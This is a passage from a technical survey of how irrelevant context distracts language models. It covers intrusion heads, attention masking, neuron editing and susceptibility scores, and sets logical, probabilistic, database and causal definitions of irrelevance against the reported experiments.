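#### From the added words to the answer

In the first step, the feed-forward blocks add information at the word "Germany" that favors associated words. An irrelevant sentence left this signal essentially unchanged, so the model had not lost its information about Germany. But the blocks also added this kind of information at "Computers", so later layers received associations with both words.

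Some attention heads then copy the identity of earlier words to the last position, where the model predicts its answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the information at one earlier word while keeping each head's attention fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the replacement word. Such heads often continue a repeated pattern by promoting "B" when "A" appears again after "A B". When the researchers removed the first "A", the heads kept only 7% to 26% of their effect on "B", so most of the copying in that test depended on the repeated pattern. The researchers call the remaining effect "parroting".

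A third group of heads, in the middle layers, attends to text that fits the question. These heads gave unrelated filler about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in a matching sentence. Support for the correct answer still fell. Even if one group of heads mostly ignores the irrelevant words, that does not remove what other components have already passed on.

#### Restoring the middle layers

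The researchers next ran each model with the irrelevant text included. At the last position, they replaced the outputs of the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with the outputs from a run without that text. They then did the same with golden text.

| Model | Lost logit restored, short text | Lost logit restored, long text | Benefit of golden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 54% | 68% |
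| Mistral-7B | 57% | 60% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No loss to restore | −6% | 33% |

The paper's summary gives ranges of 41% to 90% for recovery and 45% to 87% for the lost benefit, but neither range includes Qwen. The short irrelevant text raised Qwen's logit for the correct answer, and the repair removed 72% of that gain.

The damage to golden text is unsurprising because the replacements come from a run without context, so they tend to undo the effect of any context, helpful or harmful. The result identifies a place through which context influences the answer, but doesn't provide a way to block only the harmful influence.

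#### Choosing the intrusion heads

For a more selective repair, Kukreja's group scored individual heads. Let a be the share of attention that a head gives to the irrelevant text from the last position. Let D_clean and D_irr be the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit without and with that text. The score is the average, over many prompts, of

a × max(0, D_clean − D_irr)

Suppose a head gives the added text 30% of its attention and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.3. It scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on that prompt. If its contribution rises instead, it scores 0, so increases on some prompts do not offset drops on others. The paper calls the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

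Each head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to, so the researchers could separate the contribution of the irrelevant text. In most models, the irrelevant text supplied more than half of the added support for words like "Computers", but it had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the rest of the prompt contributed less through the heads.

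#### Masking about ten heads

The practical repair blocks attention from the last position to the context in these heads. A head's output there is P + U, where P comes from the context and U from everything else. If the context received a share a of the head's attention, blocking it removes P and scales U up to U / (1 − a), because the remaining attention shares must still add up to 1. For a head that gave the context a quarter of its attention, U grows to four thirds of its former size.

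The researchers chose about ten heads per model using factual questions, then used the same heads on four other tasks. Masking these heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. On HotpotQA with eight extra passages, masking raised Llama's accuracy from 18% to 47%; without the extra passages, its accuracy was 68%. Masking the top twenty heads, including some that also retrieve useful text, recovered only 31% of the lost accuracy.

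The 57% average is probably a little high. The paper's main results give 63% for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but the detailed scores in its appendix average 45%. Using 45% lowers the overall average to about 52%. The result for GSM-IC comes from only two models.

Recovery also leaves out cases in which the added text did not lower accuracy. One extra PubMedQA abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and masking then lowered it to 57%. The average excludes this 9-point drop because there was no loss to recover.

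#### What masking costs when the context helps

The paper mostly uses somewhat larger sets of heads to measure how much masking impairs the model's use of helpful context. This table shows the change in the correct answer's logit after masking 14 to 17 intrusion heads that were not among the top twenty retrieval heads.

| Model | Golden text | Short irrelevant text | Long irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
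| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.056 | +0.052 | +0.070 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.083 | +0.001 | +0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.107 | −0.030 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.108 | +0.159 | +0.087 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.034 | +0.150 | +0.369 |

These losses are roughly 5% to 24% of the golden text's original benefit, much less than the loss from restoring the middle layers. But the gains are also small. For Mistral, the mask's loss with golden text was larger than its gain with irrelevant text, and for Qwen the mask made all three cases worse. Masking a different set of twenty heads, chosen after excluding the top forty retrieval heads, did less harm, lowering the correct answer's probability with golden text by at most about 2%.

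The ten-head mask did no measurable harm in Llama. It changed the golden-text logit by +0.010 and the logits under irrelevant text by only +0.009 and +0.015. It is odd that a mask with so little effect on factual questions recovers so much accuracy elsewhere. Small effects may build up when a model writes a longer answer or reads many distractors, but the paper doesn't establish this.

There is little direct evidence on whether the mask lowers accuracy on the four tasks. For HotpotQA with supporting passages and no distractors, the paper reports a score with the mask only for Qwen, whose score stayed at 72%. When a factual-recall prompt contained both irrelevant and golden text, masking all the context in the twenty-head set lowered the correct answer's probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Masking only the irrelevant part requires someone to mark where it begins and ends.

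### Strengthening the use of evidence

Kim and Park (2026), in *SCoNE*, amplified a few feed-forward neurons that seemed to help the model use evidence, instead of blocking the route from context to answer. Their method, selective neuron editing, needs no further training.

In one study, researchers gave a model 100 HotpotQA questions, each with two supporting documents and eight distractors. For every neuron, they estimated how much its change in activity contributed to the correct answer. They looked for neurons whose contribution was large and varied between questions, because they reasoned that a neuron that responds equally to any document isn't selective. They then multiplied the weights of the five neurons that best fit these criteria by seven. For comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 458,752 feedforward neurons.

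Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 55.1% to 58.9% for Llama and from 54.8% to 55.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Amplifying five random neurons in Llama had no effect, so the choice of neurons mattered. That choice is somewhat fragile, because selecting neurons with 1,000 questions instead of 100 replaced two of the five and eliminated the gain on one of three question sets.

In a controlled test on HotpotQA, editing raised Llama's accuracy from 81.0% to 84.2% when the model was given two supporting documents and no distractors. With eight distractors added, editing raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.5%. The gain was 3.2 points without distractors and 5.3 points with them, so the edit mainly made the model better at using evidence and only partly reduced the harm from distractors.

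### Whether distraction has its own mechanism

The findings on intrusion heads suggest that models may contain a separate mechanism for distraction. Masking a few heads reduces the damage from distraction, and searches on different tasks find nearly the same heads. In each of four models, at least nine of the ten heads found with factual questions were also among the ten found with every other task.

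But the selection method accounts for some of the apparent separation between the ten chosen heads and the heads that find useful evidence. The score measures only harm, on prompts the researchers had already labelled irrelevant, so a head that reads all context, and is useful when the context is good, would also score highly. The researchers also removed high-scoring retrieval heads before choosing the final ten.

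Before that step, the top twenty intrusion heads and the top twenty retrieval heads had three to six in common, depending on the model. The paper calls the two groups largely distinct, but in Llama they shared three heads, while two random sets of twenty from its 1,024 heads would share only 0.4 on average. Heads that carry interference are therefore much more likely than others to carry useful evidence.

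It is also uncertain whether intrusion heads are distinct from entrainment heads. None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads were among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu's group found for capital cities, but chance alone would produce no overlap about half the time. Their positions are better evidence of a difference, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

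#### An explanation from ordinary attention

Ordinary attention could produce some of the same effects without any special component. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They asked yes-or-no questions about pictures and added unrelated Wikipedia passages, which generally made the models more likely to answer "no".

They measured a model's preference as a margin m, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If m₀ is the margin without the passage and m_c the margin with it, then

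m_c ≈ a × m₀ + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of questions, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A "yes" should therefore turn into a "no" if its original margin was below 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 87%. Only 2.3% of answers on that set changed, presumably because few were that uncertain.

A simple argument explains why the relation might take this form. Let Z_O be the total attention weight of the original input before the shares are scaled to add up to 1, and Z_C that of the added passage. The original input then keeps a share λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C). If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, the new margin is

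m_c ≈ λ × m₀ + (1 − λ) × m_C

where m_C is the margin that the passage would produce by itself. Any added text shrinks the original preference and mixes in one of its own. Consistent with this, a was below 1 even for text that supported the correct answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not a complete causal explanation, and the fitted values changed in more realistic tasks.

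The intrusion results partly fit this account. When Kukreja's group compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, the extra support for distracting words remained, but the difference in support for the correct answer became much smaller. That part of the damage may come from adding any text at all. But competition for attention can't fully explain the results, because in Llama and Mistral, most of the attention that moved to a short irrelevant sentence came from the marker at the start of the input, not from the words of the question.

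#### Limits of a successful repair

Restoring a component's normal activity can repair a model's answers without establishing what the component does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows this with attention heads used in arithmetic. Switching off five heads in a Qwen model damaged its answers to questions about clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activity while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. This might suggest that the head stores the operation to perform.

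Quirke then moved the heads' activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But activity from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.34, so the transfer had carried general information about the prompt instead of an instruction to add. A similar test for intrusion heads would move their activity from a distracted prompt into a clean one. If the heads carry a signal specific to distraction, this should worsen the answer to the clean prompt more than activity from a prompt with helpful text does.

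Newer and larger models may also differ. The ten-head sets for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B have only six heads in common. Liu and Chu found that instruction tuning reduced the average accuracy loss from added sentences by 40% to 70% in their three model families. Kukreja's group tested models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but only by copying in the internal state from a clean run, not by applying the ten-head mask.

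The four tasks used to test the mask all add text that doesn't change the answer, so they don't show whether the mask would also block text that does.

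## Definitions of irrelevance from logic and probability

Most of the experiments so far used the task designers' reference answer and called an insertion irrelevant if it didn't change that answer. If the designers chose a doubtful answer, as they may have for the donated loaves, the label is doubtful too. Definitions from logic and probability are based on the text instead. In logic, a sentence is irrelevant if it doesn't change what follows from the text, and in probability, if it doesn't change how probable the text makes each answer. Both definitions are older than language models, and both have problems with simple examples.

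### Irrelevance as a matter of what follows

Treat the context c as a set of sentences, and write c ⊢ a if the answer a follows from it. A sentence s is logically irrelevant to a question if, for every possible answer a,

c ⊢ a if and only if c + s ⊢ a

This works well for Liz's peaches, because a total of 12 apples follows from the problem with or without them.

Liz's gift of apples is harder. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of sentences also follows from any larger set that contains it. Fazio and Mascella (2023), in *Some Remarks on the Logic of Probabilistic Relevance*, list monotonicity among the three properties that define a consequence relation. So if 12 follows from the original problem, it still follows after we add that Liz gives Anna 4 apples. The added sentence either changes nothing, which makes it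 irrelevant, or contradicts the text. A contradiction wouldn't single out a new total, because in classical logic every statement follows from one, including totals of 12, 16 and 1,000. The same is true of any sentence added to a text that already settles the question.

A logician could avoid this by adding times, so that Anna has 7 apples at noon and the question is about one o'clock. But then 12 no longer follows from the original text, because someone could have given, taken or eaten apples in between. Adding the gift to the text doesn't settle the answer either, since Anna could have eaten an apple after receiving it. The gift would then be irrelevant under the definition, because neither version of the problem has an answer.

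Readers fill the gap by assuming that nothing else happened, and drop the assumption when they learn otherwise. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning. The definition above can keep its form if a non-monotonic relation replaces ⊢, so that 12 follows by default before the gift is mentioned and 16 follows after. But someone must choose the defaults, and the answers to the disputed math problems depend on that choice. If one default is that a questioner mentions only facts that matter, the answer to the kiwi problem may be 185.

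Classical logic also ignores whether two sentences are related. The encyclopedia entry *Relevance Logic* lists several resulting paradoxes. In one, if the total is 12, then "if Liz has 4 peaches, the total is 12" is also true. Logicians developed relevance logics to avoid such results. These logics typically require the two sides of a valid implication to share some content. But shared content is a poor test for irrelevant insertions. In GSM-DC, the sentence about seafood supermarkets mentioned every quantity in the solution but could not affect the answer.

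### Facts that a proof can do without

In *Irrelevance in Problem Solving*, Levy looked at the proofs a program searches through, aiming to shorten the search. For example, a program that plans journeys can skip every fact about flights if the cheapest flight costs more than the traveller can pay.

Levy calls a fact weakly irrelevant to a conclusion if at least one proof of it doesn't use the fact, and strongly irrelevant if no proof does. One of the paper's examples uses letters, but it works equally well with rules about a building:

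- Employees may enter.
- Employees hold badges.
- Badge holders may enter.
- Contractors may enter.

Suppose the records list employees but no contractors. The rule about contractors is strongly irrelevant, because no proof can use it. The first rule and the two badge rules are weakly irrelevant, because the first rule alone proves that an employee may enter, and so do the badge rules together. But a program that deletes all three can't prove that anyone may enter. Strongly irrelevant rules can therefore be deleted together safely, but this isn't true of weakly irrelevant ones. The same problem arose when two retrieved passages gave the right date.

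In Levy's system, a weakly irrelevant fact stays weakly irrelevant when new facts are added, because the proof that doesn't use it remains valid. This also follows from monotonicity, and it doesn't always hold in ordinary text. If two witnesses give the same date, a reader needs only one of their statements. If a third person then says that the first witness was lying, the reader needs the second witness's statement.

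A particular solver can also have to reason about a fact that makes no difference to the answer. "If it rains, the match is off" and "If it doesn't rain, the match is off" together mean that the match is off. The weather makes no difference, but a program given only these two sentences has to reason about rain to reach the conclusion.

### Database queries and updates

Database researchers wanted a form of irrelevance that a program could check. Levy and Sagiv (1993), in *Queries Independent of Updates*, asked when an update cannot change the result of a query. Let Q(D) be the result of a query on a database D, and let D + u be the database after an update u. The query is independent of the update if

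Q(D + u) = Q(D) for every database D

This resembles the working definition, g(c + s, q) = g(c, q), but it has to hold for every database. If the database is known, a program can run the query before and after the update and compare the results. Checking every possible database is much harder. It corresponds to asking whether a sentence about a stranger's fruit could change the answer to a given question in any surrounding text.

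Levy and Sagiv reduced the question of whether a query is independent of an update to whether two queries always give the same result. One is the original query, and the other gives the result that the original would give after the update. They worked with Datalog, a language of if–then rules that can refer to themselves, as in "an ancestor's parent is also an ancestor". In *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable*, Shmueli (1993) proved that no program can correctly decide whether two queries are equivalent for every pair of Datalog queries, and independence from updates is also undecidable.

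A program can still recognise many cases. Levy and Sagiv gave tests that never wrongly report independence, though they can miss it, and identified restricted kinds of query for which a program can always decide. No program can decide Levy's weak irrelevance for every set of Datalog rules, but a program can check strong irrelevance quickly if the rules are simple. If the rules contain comparisons such as "x is less than 3", a program can still decide strong irrelevance, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

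Levy and Sagiv (1993) point out in *Exploiting Irrelevance Reasoning to Guide Problem Solving* that their methods examine only a small part of the stored knowledge. The methods' conclusions about irrelevance therefore still hold when the rest of that knowledge changes. Limiting the check matters because, as Levy notes, a check that reads everything will generally take more work than answering the query. A similar difficulty arose for the models that audited the NoOp clauses.

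Databases can also handle the gift of apples. Some of the queries that Levy and Sagiv studied contain negation, so a new record can remove an answer. For example, a list of flights that are not cancelled gets shorter when a cancellation is added. A database could also contain the rule that each child keeps their apples unless the records show a transfer. This works because the designer has already decided what a transfer record means. The statement that five kiwis were a bit smaller than average comes with no rule for interpreting it.

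### Irrelevance as unchanged probability

Text often makes an answer more likely without proving it. The standard probabilistic definition allows for this. A sentence s is irrelevant to an answer a in a context c if

P(a | c, s) = P(a | c)

The left side is the probability of the answer given the context and the sentence, and the right side is its probability given the context alone. For s to be irrelevant to a question, the equation must hold for every possible answer. This definition can count Liz's gift as relevant, because the gift can lower the probability of 12 and raise that of 16. The formulas below omit c, which stays the same throughout.

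The economist John Maynard Keynes was one of the first to study this notion, in 1921, and found it too narrow. Suppose there is an even chance that a door is open. One witness says it is open, and an equally reliable witness says it is closed. Each report changes the probability, but together they leave it at 50%, so the pair counts as irrelevant. Gärdenfors (1991) explains in *Belief Revision and Relevance* that Keynes thought such evidence was relevant because it adds to the "weight" of an argument even when the odds stay the same. Keynes therefore proposed that s is irrelevant to a only if nothing that follows from s changes the probability of a.

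The philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed that this definition makes almost everything relevant. "Liz has 4 peaches" implies "Liz has 4 peaches or the door is open." Suppose there is a 10% chance that Liz has 4 peaches and, independently, a 50% chance that the door is open. The probability that at least one is true is 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.55. Learning that at least one is true raises the probability that the door is open to 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%, so the peaches are relevant to the door by Keynes's definition. Similar reasoning applies to nearly any pair of sentences, and only logical truths remain irrelevant.

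But Keynes had identified a real problem. Krämer (2017), in *A hyperintensional criterion of irrelevance*, argues that the standard definition doesn't capture the practical idea that an inquirer may rationally discard irrelevant evidence. The two witnesses' reports together leave the odds even, but anyone who discards both and then learns that the first witness was lying will wish they had kept the second. Software that removes "irrelevant" text from a model's input discards evidence in this sense.

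The standard definition also makes relevance symmetric. If a mother's blond hair is relevant to the color of her daughter's, then the daughter's is relevant to the mother's. Gärdenfors suggests that this conflicts with intuition, since only the mother's hair could be a cause of the daughter's. But the symmetry is useful for answering questions, because someone guessing the mother's hair color should use a sentence about the daughter's.

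### Why sentences can't be cleared one at a time

Suppose a lamp is either green or red and a door is either open or closed, with all four combinations equally likely. The table shows when each of two sentences is true.

| Lamp | Door | "The lamp is green exactly when the door is open" | "The lamp is green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Open | True | True |
| Green | Closed | False | True |
| Red | Open | False | False |
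| Red | Closed | True | False |

The first sentence rules out the two middle rows. The door is open in one of the remaining rows and closed in the other, so the chance that it is open is still 50%. The second sentence, on its own, rules out the bottom two rows and also leaves a 50% chance. Together, the sentences leave only the top row, so the door is certainly open.

A filter that tested each sentence separately would delete both and lose the answer. Ordinary text often comes close to this pattern. "Plan B includes refunds" and "Marta is on Plan B" may each give little evidence about whether Marta can get a refund, but together they show that she can.

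A filter could instead start with the full text and remove one sentence at a time. This would keep the sentences about the lamp, because removing either one changes the odds. But if two sentences both state that the door is open, removing either one changes nothing, so the filter would wrongly treat both as irrelevant. Adding sentences one at a time to an empty text would identify both duplicates as relevant but miss the sentences about the lamp. Testing every combination would handle both cases, but 20 sentences have more than a million combinations.

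Gärdenfors (1978), in *On the logic of relevance*, proposed a definition under which two irrelevant sentences are always irrelevant together. A sentence s that could be true is irrelevant to a if

P(a | s and t) = P(a)

for every sentence t that leaves the probability of a unchanged and could be true together with s. Each sentence about the lamp fails this test when the other serves as t, so both count as relevant. Gärdenfors also considered the opposite rule, that two relevant sentences are always relevant together unless they contradict each other. No definition that meets a few basic conditions can satisfy both rules without making every sentence that could be true or false relevant to every other. The conflicting witnesses are a good reason to give up the second rule if only the odds matter.

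Gärdenfors's definition doesn't make everything relevant, but it still counts too much as relevant, because t can be any sentence in the language, including one that nobody has written or is ever likely to write. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Liz has peaches, independent of whether the door is open. The sentence "Liz has peaches exactly when the door is open" leaves the probability that the door is open at 50%. Combined with "Liz has peaches", it shows that the door is open, so the peaches count as relevant. If the chance of peaches were one in three, and the language could describe only the peaches and the door, no sentence would have this effect and the peaches would be irrelevant. Relevance should not depend on how likely Liz is to have peaches.

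### Evidence for what a reader already knows

If a reader is certain that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the sentence "Germany's capital city is Berlin" can't make that answer more probable. The sentence is therefore irrelevant under the standard definition, as is "Computers are useful". The working definition from the experiments had the same fault.

Gärdenfors (1991) addresses this by first removing s from the reader's beliefs and then asking whether learning it would make a difference. A sentence s is irrelevant only if P⁻(a | s) = P⁻(a), where P⁻ is the reader's probabilities after the removal. Without the belief about Berlin, the reader is no longer certain of the answer. Learning the sentence about Berlin restores that certainty, while learning that computers are useful does not.

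However, removing one belief usually means removing others. The reader may also believe that the German parliament sits in Berlin and that it sits in the capital, which together imply that Berlin is the capital. The reader then has to give up at least one of these two beliefs, and the rules of probability don't determine which. Gärdenfors suggests giving up the beliefs the reader holds least firmly, but then relevance depends on the individual reader.

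### Whose probabilities count

Keynes hoped to avoid this dependence on the reader. According to Peden's *Probability and arguments* (2021), Keynes treated probabilities as relations between a hypothesis and evidence, like the relations of deductive logic. If that is right, a text makes an answer probable to the same degree for everyone. Bayesians usually treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so a sentence can be relevant for one person and irrelevant for another.

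A language model's own probabilities are easy to measure, but they can't be used to define distraction. If a sentence about peaches leads a model to answer 16 instead of 12, the sentence has changed the model's probabilities. A definition based on those probabilities would count the sentence as relevant, so no sentence that distracts a model could ever count as irrelevant.

Using frequencies in a collection of texts avoids this circularity, but it makes accidental patterns count as relevant. If most school problems that contain the word "smaller" require subtraction, the word is evidence for subtracting, and a model that subtracts the small kiwis is following the more frequent pattern. Causal definitions such as counterfactual invariance are meant to exclude this kind of dependence.

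An ideal reader would know the language, the situation and people's reasons for mentioning things. This is the most sensible choice, but researchers would have to agree on what such a reader believes. The earlier calculation about Oliver's kiwis gave very different results under different assumptions about how often people mention irrelevant facts. Researchers can use the probabilistic definition to state this disagreement precisely, but not to settle it.

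### Models' confidence after irrelevant evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models satisfy the equation. The models answered questions and stated how confident they were, first with no evidence and then with evidence from another question in the same dataset.

| Model and questions | Confidence, no evidence | Confidence, irrelevant evidence | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy, irrelevant evidence |
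|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, school math | 74.0% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, school math | 92.4% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Confidence fell in five of the six comparisons. On the science and trivia questions, GPT-4o changed less than GPT-3.5. GPT-4o answered only 200 questions in each set, so its accuracy losses of at most 4.5 points could be due to chance. Confidence also tended to fall when the researchers estimated it from the models' word probabilities, but not clearly when they estimated it from repeated answers.

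These figures test the equation only indirectly. The equation concerns the probability of one particular answer, but the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, which could change when the evidence was added. If a model reports 90% confidence in "osmosis" without the evidence and 70% confidence in "diffusion" with it, the 20-point difference is not a change in the probability of either answer.

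Evidence from another field, such as a math solution before a science question, affected the models less. Off-topic sentences also distracted models less in GSM-IC. Kim and colleagues suggest that models come closer to satisfying the equation as the evidence becomes more irrelevant. But the equation either holds or doesn't, so it doesn't allow for degrees of irrelevance. If neither a paragraph about volcanoes nor a math solution should affect an answer about cells, both are equally irrelevant, and they differ only in how closely they resemble the question.

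Steady confidence isn't always a good sign. In another condition, the researchers gave the models the correct evidence along with sentences that contradicted about half of it. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence was 94.3% with the correct evidence alone and 94.5% with the contradictions, so by that measure the contradictions were irrelevant. The model may have recognised the true statements from training, but a reader new to the subject would have good reason to be less confident.

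### Susceptibility scores

Susceptibility measures how much contexts in general influence a model's answer. Kevin Du and other researchers proposed the score in 2024, and Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, developed a faster way to estimate it. For a question q, the score is

χ(q) = I(C; A | q)

where C is the context, A is the model's answer and I is their mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is therefore high if someone who knew which context the model had read could predict its answer much better. It is zero if the model gives each answer with the same probability whatever the context.

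Suppose a model receives two contexts equally often and has to name the capital of Ireland. It answers "Dublin" 95% of the time with one context and 51% of the time with the other, and otherwise answers "Rome". Its most likely answer is "Dublin" with both contexts, so a test that recorded only that answer would find no effect. The susceptibility score is about 0.2 bits. It would be 1 bit if one context always led to "Dublin" and the other always to "Rome".

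The score doesn't show whether the context should have had this influence. One model might answer "open" after reading "The door is open" and "closed" after reading "The door is closed". Another might answer "open" after a sentence about peaches and "closed" after one about plums. If each model receives its two sentences equally often, both score 1 bit, although only the first uses relevant text.

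The original method estimates the score by running the model on many contexts. The faster method uses none. It calculates how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the question, and it took about a seventieth as long as a test with 256 contexts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods ranked open questions fairly similarly (correlation 0.76) but agreed less on yes-or-no questions (0.47). The faster method relies on an assumption about how contexts change the numbers, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical basis.

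With this shortcut, they found that larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, were no less susceptible than smaller ones. The larger models may still have been harder to distract, since responding more to useful text and less to useless text could leave the total about the same. Scoring relevant and irrelevant contexts separately could reveal this, but someone would first have to sort them.

### A pronoun for someone else

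In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested contexts that are irrelevant by the logical definition. In one example, the model has to choose "she" or "he" for the blank in "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." The blank refers to the customer, whose gender is unknown. They then added a sentence before this one, "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair," or the same sentence with "he". The added pronoun refers to the technician, so it implies nothing about the customer's gender.

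They tested 360 sentences on five open models with between 7 and 22 billion parameters. In all five, "she" in the added sentence made the model more likely to choose a feminine pronoun for the other person. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" usually had a smaller effect. Without an added sentence, four models' choices correlated with common stereotypes about people's roles. When the added sentence contained a gendered pronoun, only Llama's choices still correlated significantly with those stereotypes, and only when the pronoun was masculine.

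The added pronoun may not be completely irrelevant under the probabilistic definition. A writer might give two characters different genders to make them easier to tell apart, and a reader could learn to expect this. The researchers acknowledge that a comparison with people would be valuable but did not run one, so the size of a reasonable shift is unknown.

The models may also have misidentified the person the blank referred to. When the researchers asked them to choose between the two people, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 74%, while guessing would give 50%. If a model links the blank to the technician, it is right to repeat the technician's pronoun, and its mistake is in identifying the person rather than in judging whether the added sentence matters.

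### Contextuality-by-Default

Kumar and colleagues asked whether the models simply repeated the added pronoun or depended on it in a more complicated way. They used Contextuality-by-Default, a method that compares how two quantities are related in two contexts.

Here the two quantities are the technician's pronoun, T, and the customer's, K. The two contexts are the two possible orders of the sentences. In order 1, the researchers set the technician's pronoun and the model chooses the customer's. In order 2, they set the customer's and the model chooses the technician's. Count "she" as +1 and "he" as −1, and let angle brackets stand for an average. The average product ⟨TK⟩ is +1 if the two pronouns always match, −1 if they always differ, and 0 if they match half the time. The score is

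ΔC = |⟨TK⟩₁ − ⟨TK⟩₂| − |⟨T⟩₁ − ⟨T⟩₂| − |⟨K⟩₁ − ⟨K⟩₂|

The first term measures how much the relation between the pronouns changes from one order to the other. The other two subtract the most that changes in the separate averages could explain. If ⟨K⟩ rises from 0 to 0.2, for example, at least 10% of the customer's pronouns must change from "he" to "she". Changing 10% of them can move ⟨TK⟩ by at most 0.2. If ⟨TK⟩ moves further than the changes in both averages can explain together, at least one pronoun must depend on the order more than the change in its own average shows. The score is then above zero, and the researchers call the dependence irreducible.

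In an invented example, "she" and "he" appear equally often in the first sentence, so the averages that the researchers control, ⟨T⟩₁ and ⟨K⟩₂, are both 0. In order 1, the model chooses "she" 80% of the time after "she" and 30% of the time after "he", which gives ⟨TK⟩₁ = 0.5 and ⟨K⟩₁ = 0.1. In order 2, it chooses "she" 55% of the time after "she" and 45% of the time after "he", which gives ⟨TK⟩₂ = 0.1 and ⟨T⟩₂ = 0. The score is 0.4 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is positive because the model follows the first pronoun much more closely in order 1 than in order 2.

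The study tested 180 pairs of sentences. The share of pairs with a positive score was 19% for Qwen2.5-7B, 22% for Llama-3.1-8B, 27% for gpt-oss-20b, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4.

The formula in the paper's appendix can't have produced these results. It calculates ⟨TK⟩ by multiplying the average of T by the average of K, which ignores how often the pronouns match. This way, ΔC can never be above zero. The researchers probably used the standard formula and misprinted it, but only their code could confirm this.

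The percentages also depend on details of the test. A pair counted if its score was positive with either order of the two answer options. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs had a positive score when the prompt listed the masculine option first, but only 3% did when it listed the feminine option first. Any score above zero counted, so some borderline pairs could have counted by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because many of the same pairs had positive scores when the researchers reran gpt-oss-20b with more or less randomness in its answers.

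### When irreducible dependence is legitimate

A model can get a positive score without making a mistake. The same formula can compare two different texts instead of two orders. Suppose one text states that the technician and the customer have the same gender, and the other states that they have different genders. With no further information, a careful reader gives each person an even chance of being a woman, so ⟨T⟩ and ⟨K⟩ are 0 for both texts. But ⟨TK⟩ is +1 for the first text and −1 for the second. The score is therefore 2, the highest possible, even though the reader has understood both texts correctly.

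The example of the lamp and the door has the same structure. Given either "The lamp is green exactly when the door is open" or "The lamp is green exactly when the door is closed", the lamp is as likely to be green as not, and the door is as likely to be open as closed. But a reader who then learns the lamp's color should reach opposite conclusions about the door, depending on which statement was given.

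A model can also depend on irrelevant text without getting a positive score. If the model always repeats the first pronoun, ⟨TK⟩ is +1 in both orders and ΔC is 0, even though the technician's pronoun should not determine the customer's. Contextuality-by-Default can therefore show that a relation changes between contexts, but deciding whether the change is a mistake requires a separate argument about what the text means.

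## Causal and relational definitions and what can be verified

Causal definitions are meant to exclude accidental patterns, such as the link between the word "smaller" and subtraction in school problems. The test is whether changing one feature, with everything else fixed, would change a model's prediction. Computer security researchers have used a similar test since the 1980s to state which users of a system may influence what other users see. Both tests are precise, and programs can sometimes check them, but someone must first decide which influences are unwelcome.

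### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the causal test into a definition. Let X be a text and f(X) a model's prediction from it. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the type of cuisine in a restaurant review. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if, ignoring cases with probability zero,

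f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A program that judges whether a review is favourable should therefore treat "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" alike.

In the apple problem, Z could be the number of peaches Liz has. X(4) and X(40) differ only in that number, and an invariant model gives the same total of apples for both. But if Z is whatever Liz does in the story, X(z) may contain the peaches and X(z′) the gift of apples, and an invariant model must get one of them wrong. The definition takes Z as given, and Veitch and colleagues write that each analyst must judge whether a dependence is "spurious" for the problem at hand.

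Even with Z settled, nobody can check the definition on ordinary data, because each real review exists in only one version. Veitch's group therefore looked for a statistical sign of invariance, and found that the right sign depends on the direction of causation. A film's star rating influences the words of the review, so a model that predicts ratings should give similar predictions for comedies and romances with the same true rating. A review's text influences whether readers vote it helpful, so a model that predicts those votes should have the same distribution of predictions for favourable and unfavourable reviews overall, provided no selection effect in the data links favourable reviews to helpful ones.

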